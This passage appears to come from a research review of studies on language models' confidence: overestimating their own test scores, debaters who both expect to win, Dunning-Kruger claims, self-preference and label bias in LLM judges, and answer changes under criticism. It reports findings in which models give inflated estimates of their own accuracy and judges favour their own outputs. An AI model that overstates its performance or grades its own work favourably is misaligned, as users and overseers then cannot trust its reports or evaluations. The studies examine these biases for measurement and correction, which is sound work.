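On two of the tasks, participants predicted the results of American football games or the winners of nine Oscars, then estimated how many of their predictions would be correct. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right and got 66.4%. Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%, while people estimated 58.7% and got 60.6%. For the Oscars, Gemini, Bard's successor, estimated that it would get 6.1 winners right and got 6.1, while people estimated 4.3 and got 3.7. The chatbot results come from few conversations,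 one a week for the football and 15 with each model for the Oscars.

The other three tasks asked for an estimate both before and after. Participants named what 20 quick sketches showed, answered 22 trivia questions, or answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had better grades than its men's team. They first did a short practice round and saw the correct answers. Then they predicted their total for the main round, completed it without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. These are the averages:

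| Task | Participant | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
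| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

ChatGPT and Gemini overestimated their totals before every task and raised their estimates afterwards. Gemini's result on the sketches is the most extreme. It predicted that it would recognise 10 of the 20, recognised about one, and then estimated that it had recognised 14. Before making the prediction, it had seen the right answers to five practice sketches, and at the same accuracy it probably got at most one of those right.

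Cash and colleagues conclude that people generally learned from doing the task, while the models largely did not. In the university's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel went further and wrote that only the humans appeared able to adjust. However, Haiku's estimates improved on both of its tasks.

The table suggests a more cautious reading, because a habit of giving a lower number after any test would produce much the same averages as learning from it. After every test, the average estimate rose for ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet and fell for people and Haiku. The rise made Sonnet more accurate on the trivia, where it had started too low, but less accurate on the university questions, where it had started almost exactly right. The fall made people more accurate on two tasks, but on the trivia it took them from nearly right to almost two below their real score.

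People's individual errors give better evidence of learning. On the sketches, the average distance between a person's estimate and their own score fell from 2.95 to 2.36, although the average estimate fell by only 0.2. If everyone had lowered their estimate by 0.2, the error could have shrunk by at most 0.2, so at least some people must have moved towards their own scores. The other two tasks offer no such evidence, because the error on the university questions fell by no more than a general drop in estimates could explain, and the error on the trivia did not improve.

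Individual errors also show that people were not especially good at this. After the university questions, the average person's estimate was off by 4.3, compared with 1.5 for Sonnet, 3.6 for Gemini and Haiku, and 6.6 for ChatGPT. People's average estimate looks accurate because some guessed too high and others too low. Cash and colleagues made 24 such comparisons across all five tasks, and the model's error was smaller than people's in 13, about the same in four and larger in seven.

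Cash and colleagues suspect that a model's estimate can get worse after the test because models, unlike people, don't experience how easily an answer came to mind. That may be right, but a model could improve its estimate without this experience. It had given a confidence for every answer, and adding those up would at least have made its estimated total consistent with them.

Estimating how many answers are right is also different from identifying which ones are right. On the university questions, Sonnet's estimated total was only one too high on average, but its confidence in individual answers barely distinguished right from wrong (AUROC .52). Gemini's estimated total for the sketches was off by more than 13, but its AUROC was .74, though that figure is based on only about 28 correct guesses in 600.

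A hundred conversations with one model show how much its replies vary on these questions, but they aren't equivalent to testing a hundred people, and they don't show how the model would do on other questions. There were only 22 trivia questions, which the researchers had made hard to look up.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Measuring overconfidence usually requires knowing which answers are right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured it without an answer key. They held 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, in the first half of 2025. In each debate, two models argued opposite sides of a policy question in three rounds: an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

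Suppose one debater states 80% and the other 70%. Exactly one of them will win, so their actual results add up to 100% whatever the judges decide, while their stated chances add up to 150%. The extra 50 points, divided between two debaters, give an average overconfidence of 25. The same holds for any number of debates without ties, because half of all debaters win:

overconfidence = average stated chance − 50

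This matters because Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable verdicts. They tried a jury of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 38% of the debates and gave 72% of them to the side opposing the motion. Even if that side really had an advantage, the two sides' average chance of winning would still be 50%.

The average stated chances, in per cent, were:

| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
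|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy of itself, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy of itself, with the chance of winning given as 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

When debating different models, the debaters were overconfident by 23 points at the start and 33 at the end. In 62% of these debates, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more. Individual models' average opening estimates ranged from 65% to 79%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception when it debated itself, with an average opening estimate of 43% and very wide variation.

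Prasad and Nguyen call high confidence on both sides of a debate a logical impossibility. This goes too far, because each debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Two poker players with strong hands can both reasonably be 80% sure of winning, because neither can see the other's cards. But they will also be dealt weak hands, and over many games the average confidence of two calibrated players has to be 50%. Private information can therefore justify high confidence on both sides of a single debate, but not an average of 83% or the rise between rounds. A new speech may raise or lower a calibrated debater's confidence, but the average over both sides should stay at 50%.

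The numbers may not be pure probabilities. The prompt presented them as bets in dollars, so a model might have bet 73 dollars on what it considered a 60% chance. Still, the models told that their chance was 50% made an average opening bet of exactly 50, which suggests that most treated the bet as a probability.

People also overrate their chances in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite an older study in which American college debaters put their own chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

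### Comparing oneself with others

Expecting to win more debates than one does is a form of overplacement, because winning means doing better than the opponent. Moore and Healy's finding that people wrongly thought they had beaten others on an easy quiz suggests one explanation. A chatbot can easily write a well-organised speech, and if it makes too little allowance for an equally good one from its opponent, it will expect to win.

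That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because information about the opponent hardly helped. Models told that they faced an equally capable opponent still started with an average confidence of 64%. In another version, Prasad and Nguyen told each model that its opponent, really a copy of itself, was a highly skilled debater, and the average starting confidence was 63.9%. Giving the models the figure of 50% had a much larger effect, perhaps because they simply repeated it.

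Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, used role-play to study overplacement. They had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer questions and state their confidence while playing a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman. They compared each model's overconfidence in these roles with its overconfidence when answering as itself. The models' confidence followed stereotypes about the roles, but their accuracy stayed the same.

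If a model states less confidence when answering as a layman but gets just as many answers right, that is weak evidence about how it judges its rank, because it has imitated how a layman might talk without comparing its results with anybody else's. For a direct test, researchers could give several models the same exam, ask each one where it ranked, and check the replies against the real ranking. They would have to tell each model which other models took it and how those models usually perform, since a model's training data contain little about models released later. Otherwise a wrong answer might reflect only missing information.

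A model that overestimates its score may still judge its rank correctly. ChatGPT-4o overestimated its trivia total by more than three points, but it outscored the average person by two. It would probably have been right if it had claimed to be better than most people at these questions.

### Do the weakest overrate themselves most?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves most. They argued that this happens because doing a task well and recognising good work take much the same skill. Someone with poor grammar, for example, makes more mistakes and is also worse at noticing them. The pattern became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

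*The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (Singh, Devkota and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find the Dunning-Kruger effect in language models. The researchers gave nine models 40 questions and recorded each model's confidence before and after each answer. GPT-4 was highly confident about all 40 answers but got 15 wrong. This is ordinary overconfidence, whereas the Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference in overconfidence between weak and strong performers. The researchers themselves warned that their evidence was not definitive.

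*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests the claim on a much larger scale, with six models and multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models ranged from Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4o and o1. The study subtracts a model's accuracy from its average confidence and looks for the effect in two places, between weak and strong models and between one model's weak and strong languages. It reports both. Mistral and Phi-3, another small model, overestimated themselves, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were also more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about Python and JavaScript. (This comparison between languages is the hard-easy effect under another name.)

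Some of the study's measurements cannot support these conclusions. Besides asking for a confidence in each answer, the researchers showed the model pairs of questions and asked which it was more confident of answering. They turned these choices into ratings with a method used to rank chess players, counting the chosen question as the winner of each match, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. These ratings can rank the questions, but they don't show how many the model expects to get right. A model sure of every answer could produce the same ratings as a model sure of none. If the ratings average around .5 for every model, a model with 30% accuracy will look 20 points overconfident and one with 80% accuracy will look 30 points underconfident, whatever their real confidence.

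The correlations in the study are also hard to interpret. They relate accuracy to the gap between stated confidence and these ratings, not to the gap between confidence and accuracy. They are positive, so the gap is largest where models do best. The figures for the six models are identical to those for the 37 languages, including a *p*-value of about two in 100 million. A correlation of .775 across only six models could not produce so small a value, so the row for models is probably a copying error. Comparing stated confidence directly with accuracy gives better evidence.

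### The statistical objection

Even that comparison can mislead, because the same score is used to identify the weak performers and is then subtracted from their self-estimates.

Suppose a class takes a 20-question test. A student's ability is the score she would average over many such tests. Abilities centre on 10 with a variance of 9, and luck adds a variance of 5 to any one score. Every student knows her ability exactly and gives it as her estimate. Only 9 / (9 + 5), or 64%, of the variance in scores comes from ability. If both ability and luck follow a bell curve, the students who scored 4 have an average ability of:

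10 − 0.64 × (10 − 4) = 6.1

The low-scoring students' estimates average 6.1, so they seem to have overestimated themselves by about 2 points. Students who scored 16 have an average ability of 13.9, so they seem to have underestimated themselves by the same amount. Every student in this class knows their own ability exactly, but selecting the lowest scores also selects students who had bad luck.

The pattern gets stronger if students have only a vague idea of their ability. Sensible guesses would then lie between each student's own impression and the class average, as in Moore and Healy's quiz. If guesses fall halfway on average, students who scored 4 will guess 8.1 and students who scored 16 will guess 11.9, so the weak students overestimate their scores by about 4 points and the strong ones underestimate theirs by about as much. The weak students still judge themselves no less accurately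 than the strong ones do, and the effect that Kruger and Dunning described requires evidence that they judge themselves less accurately.

Luck has little effect on the comparison between models. The study has over 29,000 questions, so chance would move a model's overall accuracy by well under a percentage point. Luck matters more for single languages. Ceylon has only 90 questions, so a model's accuracy on it is uncertain by about five points.

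One of the study's extra checks has the same problem. The researchers sampled several answers from the same model at a setting that increases random variation, treated the samples as separate participants, and reported a stronger effect than among different models. But samples from one model all have the same ability, so any differences between their scores are due to chance.

The other half of the objection, that everyone's self-estimate is vague, could also still apply to the comparison between models. Suppose three models all state 80% confidence and get 50%, 70% and 90% right. The weakest is overconfident by 30 points, the middle one is overconfident by 10, and the strongest is underconfident by 10. This miscalibration is real and matters to anyone using the weakest model, but the strongest model is no better than the others at adjusting its confidence to its accuracy. Tian and colleagues'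 judges came close to this pattern. The study does not establish whether its effect is statistical.

If weaker models really had less insight, their confidence should also be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some results fit this. On trivia, the small models Cacioli tested had much lower AUROCs than the two newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested, though the two studies used different questions and prompts.

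Cash and colleagues' models answered the same questions, and their results don't fit the prediction. Gemini got the fewest trivia questions right, but its AUROC of .62 was second only to Sonnet's .65 and well above Haiku's .48. On the university questions, Sonnet got the most right and had the lowest AUROC. With only four models, and confidence that was often close to useless, these results are not enough to reject the Dunning-Kruger explanation, but they give no reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that models of all abilities state similar confidence.

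## Judging one's own work: ownership, self-labels and self-preference

Suppose the school's model also writes sample essays, and the school asks it whether its own essay or another model's is better. The model may show self-preference, favoring its own writing even when nobody has said who wrote each essay. It may also show a label effect, scoring an essay higher because the prompt calls the essay "your own". A chat is one text in which markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the model can also show ownership bias, which is higher confidence in an answer when it appears in the model's own turn than when the same answer appears in the user's.

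A developer who asks a chatbot to check the answer it has just given may get all three at once. Separating them takes three different experiments:

| Effect | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The text, with no author named | Whether the judge is the model that wrote it |
| Label effect | The text and the judge | Whether the prompt attributes the text to the judge |
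| Ownership bias | The answer and the judge | Whether the answer stands in the model's turn or the user's |

### Favouring text one wrote

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare pairs of news article summaries. One summary in each pair was the judge's own, and the other came from another model or a person. The prompt did not say which was which. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's confidence over the two.

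They had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could detect a bias, much as Prasad and Nguyen did with their debates. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about the quality of their two summaries, GPT-4's confidence that its own was better and GPT-3.5's confidence that its own was better would add up to 100%. The sum was higher for every pair of models.

This shows that the judges disagree, each favouring its own summaries, but not that either is wrong. A model that rates short summaries higher will write short ones and then prefer them, but it would also prefer a short summary by anyone else. The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%. Llama 2's choices are therefore weak evidence of any preference between the summaries.

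Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a trained model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

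Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed instead that self-preference comes from familiarity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for text the model wrote itself. If judges give higher scores to any text they predict well, they will favour their own even without recognising it.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. They measured self-preference as a ratio, which is above 1 when a judge favours itself. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for answers about health, so familiarity could account for nearly all of the self-preference on the health questions but not on the programming tasks. For programming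 outputs that the judge recognised as its own, the ratio rose to 1.88, which fits the recognition explanation better.

### How much of the preference is deserved

A good writer should often prefer its own text. Say the school runs 100 comparisons and the model chooses its own essay in 60 of them. Compared with an even split, it seems to favour itself by 10 points. But if a panel of teachers finds that its essay really was better in 55 of the comparisons, only 5 points are left to explain:

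unexplained self-choice = 60 − 55 = 5

These 5 points are the number of errors in the model's favour minus the number against it. The model may have chosen its own essay in 52 of the 55 cases where that essay was better and in 8 of the 45 where it was worse, which would be 8 errors in its favour and 3 against it.

An unbiased judge wouldn't necessarily choose its own essay 55 times either. If it picks the better essay 80% of the time, regardless of who wrote it, it will choose its own 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53 times. The model chose its own essay 7 points more often than that judge would.

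*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined how much self-preference is deserved, using questions with checkable answers in maths, general knowledge and programming. Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of .77 to .82.

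Models that preferred their own answers were mostly right to do so. In pairs of maths answers where only one was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one in these pairs.

Some of the 86% probably has nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may find the same mistake convincing in anybody's work. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore count only how much more often a judge favours its own bad answer than a similarly bad one by a model of similar ability. If Qwen chose the other model's answer 80% of the time, its self-preference would be 6 points. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM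 Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Roytburg and colleagues traced almost 90% of the self-preference they measured to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers.

Writing out their reasoning before the verdict made the judges choose their own wrong answers less often, and models trained to reason at length chose them least often. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend writing out the reasoning first as a remedy. This may work by helping the judge solve the problem rather than by making it more impartial, but it is a good remedy either way.

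For questions without a checkable answer, researchers can hold the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank it third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 2. Because everyone ranks the same answer, its quality cancels out, but differences in judging preferences remain. A model that writes short answers and ranks short answers higher than other judges do will still appear to favour its own work.

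Chae and colleagues removed the effect of the models' own writing style by having them choose from sentences they hadn't written. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, received the same list of 200 one-sentence ideas for a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model repeatedly picked the 20 it considered most useful. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made them. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple statistical method to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

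On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so Kimi's high scores for them may reflect their quality. After adjusting for selection quality and judge severity, Chae and colleagues estimated average self-preference at 0.18 points. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

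The conclusion that self-preference disappears is a little too strong. When the analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.08 to 0.44, and individual judges varied widely around it. The experiment gives no good evidence that models in general favour their own selections, but some models may.

### Pulling judges towards their average

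In *UDA*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct self-preference without human ratings. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 answered 500 prompts and then judged the answers in pairs, including their own. The small model GLM-4-Flash won 18% of its comparisons when other models judged and 34% when it was the judge. GPT-4o won 42% when other models judged but 26% when it was the judge, a gap of the same size in the opposite direction.

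The researchers turned each judge's verdicts into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess. After every comparison, a model's rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one comparison counts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose a different *K* for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value between them. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer. Its training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average across all ten judges.

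Before the correction, the models rated themselves between 21% below and 56% above the other judges' average on 100 new prompts with human ratings. The correction narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from .65 to .81.

However, the plain average of the ten judges correlated with the human ratings at .89, higher than the corrected judges did. A developer who can run ten judges might as well average them, so the correction is more useful to someone who can run only one. Neither method removes a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers, because the average contains it too.

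Agreement between judges is also a poor measure of success. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with the human ratings fell to .51, which is worse than with no correction.

### The same work under two labels

Panickssery and colleagues also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their label. There was no clear effect for any model on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

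When labels use real names, a judge may be reacting to a model's reputation, not to whether the work is its own. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised the scores given by models from several companies, which made Claude appear to favour itself. Chae and colleagues avoided names in their own experiment by describing a selection of story ideas as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each description was true half the time.

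Every judge gave higher scores under the self label, by 0.43 points on average. Who had really made the selection had no detectable effect. Chae and colleagues then compared the labelled scores with each judge's earlier scores for the same selections without a label. These are the changes for six of the ten judges, with the gap between the two labels added:

| Judge | Self label | Other label | Gap |
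|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same gap, so they would favour themselves about equally in a contest between labelled entries. But GPT-5.5 marked other models' work down, whereas Claude marked its own up. This difference matters when a judge scores each piece of work separately against a pass mark. GPT-5.5 would fail too much work labelled as another model's, even if it never graded its own.

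This reading depends on the unlabelled score being neutral, which it may not be. If GPT-5.5 tends to treat unlabelled work as its own, a self label adds no information and the whole gap will look like a penalty on others. The label "another language model" could also lower a score because it mentions a language model at all, rather than because it attributes the work to a different one. A label such as "a selection made earlier" or "a person's selection" would help to separate these possibilities. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, which suggests that adding any label can change a score.

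Chae and colleagues created another difficulty by pairing each judge's own selections with others to which it had given almost the same unlabelled score. GPT-5.5 usually scored its own selections higher, so the matched pairs were likely to include some of its own with unusually low scores or some of other models' with unusually high ones. Such scores are partly chance and tend to move back towards the average on a second scoring, whatever the label. Unless the rises and falls cancelled out, the unlabelled scores were slightly off as a baseline. This doesn't affect the gap between the labels, because the same selections carried both.

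A self label can raise some scores and lower others. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that the models had written and another model had then rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the self label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. They give no reason for the drop, which is hard to explain as simple favoritism toward one's own work.

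### The same answer in two places

A conversation can also imply authorship without stating it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that implied authorship mattered more than an explicit statement.

The most direct test of ownership bias is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, Findings of the ACL). The researchers used MMLU, a large set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They placed each option in either the model's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely it was to be right. The model therefore rated all four options, including ones it would not have chosen.

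They measured confidence in three ways. They asked whether the answer was true and read the token probability of "true", they asked for a percentage, and they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. This table shows how many points higher confidence was when the option stood in the model's turn:

| Model | Token probability | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
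| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average of the six | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

All the differences are in the same direction, but their size varies widely by model and method. When the models state their confidence, Llama 3.1 70B shows almost no bias, while Qwen3 30B shows a very large one. GPT-5.2, the only closed model, has a smaller bias than the average of the others on all three measures. The bias also appeared on school maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the list of options, averaging between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

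Chatbots are known for agreeing with their users. If that tendency had dominated here, confidence would have been higher for the user's answers.

The prompts for percentages and phrases asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn, but about "the answer" when it was in the user's turn. Part of the 18- and 27-point differences may therefore come from the label. Repeating the test with "the answer" in both prompts would show how much.

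A model also has some reason to trust an answer more when it appears in its own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats such an answer as one it must have been confident about, since otherwise it would have written something else. In ordinary use, that is good evidence that the answer is right. With chat formatting, the six models chose the right option 73% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the experiment, however, each wrong option appears in the model's turn as often as the right one. The model can still see the question and could assess the option directly, so whose turn the option appears in should make little difference to a model that knows the subject.

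### Does the remedy improve calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The developer copies the question and the model's answer into a user's turn, as if the user had supplied both, and then asks for the confidence. On MMLU this reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from .29 to .19 for token probabilities, from .61 to .43 for percentages and from .50 to .24 for phrases. (The chat format accounted for only part of the problem, since most of the miscalibration came with post-training.)

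These figures overstate the remedy's benefit. Only one of the four options is right, so confidence should average 25% and the four confidences should add up to 100%. A model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of 0 even if it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the model's turn the confidences added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, and in the user's turn to between 135% and 243%. When confidence is this much too high, almost anything that lowers it will reduce ECE.

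Take a model that gives the right option 80% and each wrong option 60% when they stand in its own turn, and 60% and 40% when they stand in the user's:

ECE, model's turn = ¼ × .20 + ¾ × .60 = .50

ECE, user's turn = ¼ × .40 + ¾ × .40 = .40

Expected calibration error (ECE) has improved by 0.10, but the model's confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones exactly as well as before. Subtracting 20 points from every score would have had the same result.

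The published averages look much like this. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered stated percentages by 18.1 points and their ECE by 17.9. The corresponding drops were 26.8 and 26.1 for phrases, and 15.8 and 9.8 for token probabilities. A substantial part of the reduction in token-probability confidence therefore did not improve calibration.

Most people who ask for a model's confidence want its confidence in the answer it chose. For these models and questions, that confidence should average about 73%, not the 25% expected across all four options. A drop of 18 points would make a model that states 90% almost exactly right, but would leave one that states 75% underconfident by 16 points. Averages over all four options cannot show which would happen.

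The other question sets are closer to ordinary use because the model rated a single answer to each question, rather than four options of which only one was correct. ECE was still lower when the answer appeared in the user's turn, by 6 to 18 points on average depending on the questions and the method. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from rating three wrong options for every right one. But subtracting a fixed amount from the ratings might have lowered ECE as much here too.

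Moving the answer to the user's turn would be better than subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score if it lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the two separately and found no clear difference in general. However, the models gave one group of wrong answers up to 60% confidence in their own turn and close to 0% in the user's, so moving these answers helped the models reject mistakes. The study does not report AUROC, which would show whether such cases were common enough to improve discrimination overall.

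The remedy takes one extra request, so it is worth trying. A developer with a few hundred marked answers can compare AUROC for the two positions. If the AUROC is the same, calibrating the original confidence on the marked answers would probably work as well.

### Sticking to an answer and giving in to criticism

Ownership should also make a model slow to change its answers, yet chatbots often abandon a correct one as soon as someone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested both tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and asked it which of two numbers was a given city's latitude.

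After Gemma had answered, the researchers used a second prompt to let it reconsider. In half the cases its first answer was still visible in its own turn, and in the other half they had replaced it with "xx". This hid the answer from Gemma, because a language model has no memory of its answer beyond the text of the conversation. The second prompt also described a fictional model, whose advice the researchers could choose freely. It gave the model's accuracy as between 50% and 100%, and stated that the model agreed, disagreed or had given an answer that the prompt did not reveal.

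Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the answer was shown and no advice was given, Gemma never changed it. Its confidence in the answer also rose by about 21 points when the answer was shown, although it had received no new information.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct answer in place, so it was not just copying. In another version, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. Showing the answer then no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

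That last result is hard to defend as rational, because another model's answer is separate evidence and should count for at least as much as seeing one's own answer again. But the experiment does not show whether Gemma responded to the answer's position or to its label, because the original prompt both left the answer in Gemma's turn and called it "your original answer".

Gemma also gave far too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and a model that is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule:

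odds after the advice = (.80 / .20) × (.30 / .70) = 1.7

If Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and then encounters disagreement that should lower its confidence to 63% under Bayes' rule, it should keep the answer. But when its first answer was hidden, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows on average. In this example, its confidence would drop to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Gemma weighed agreement almost correctly, at 1.1 times the proper amount.

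With two options, a rational model should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, the model should keep any answer it is more than 60% sure of. Gemma, with its answer hidden, usually switched unless it was at least 92% sure. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched when it was less than 77% sure. In ordinary conversation, people rarely mention a second opinion they consider worthless, so a model may have learned to take any objection seriously. But the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, and Gemma did not use it properly.

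The two biases can hide each other. This table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below what Bayes' rule gives, in percentage points:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the adviser disagreed and Gemma could see its own answer, its average confidence was still 8.6 points too high, because its bias toward its own answer more than offset its overreaction to the disagreement. A test that leaves the first answer visible, as normal chats do, could therefore fail to show how strongly the model reacts to disagreement.

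GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, and GPT-4o gave too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues could not check whether o1-preview also overweighted disagreement, because OpenAI does not release its token probabilities. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they chose between two short options. A model defending a long piece of work has much more of its own text in view and may be less likely to change its position.

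## Why stated confidence runs high and what lowers it

Ownership bias explains only part of a chatbot's excess confidence. A larger part comes with post-training, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they compared six chatbots with their base models, the versions that exist before post-training. They read the token probabilities for the answer letters on MMLU questions. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, they also ran the tuned models without it. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

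| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .066 | .118 | .167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .057 | .080 | .109 |
| Qwen3 4B | .043 | .240 | .242 |
| Qwen3 30B | .040 | .113 | .137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .062 | .384 | .421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .103 | .223 | .245 |
| Average | .062 | .193 | .220 |

Post-training added .131 to the average error and the chat format added .027. The models' accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training, but their confidence rose by more.

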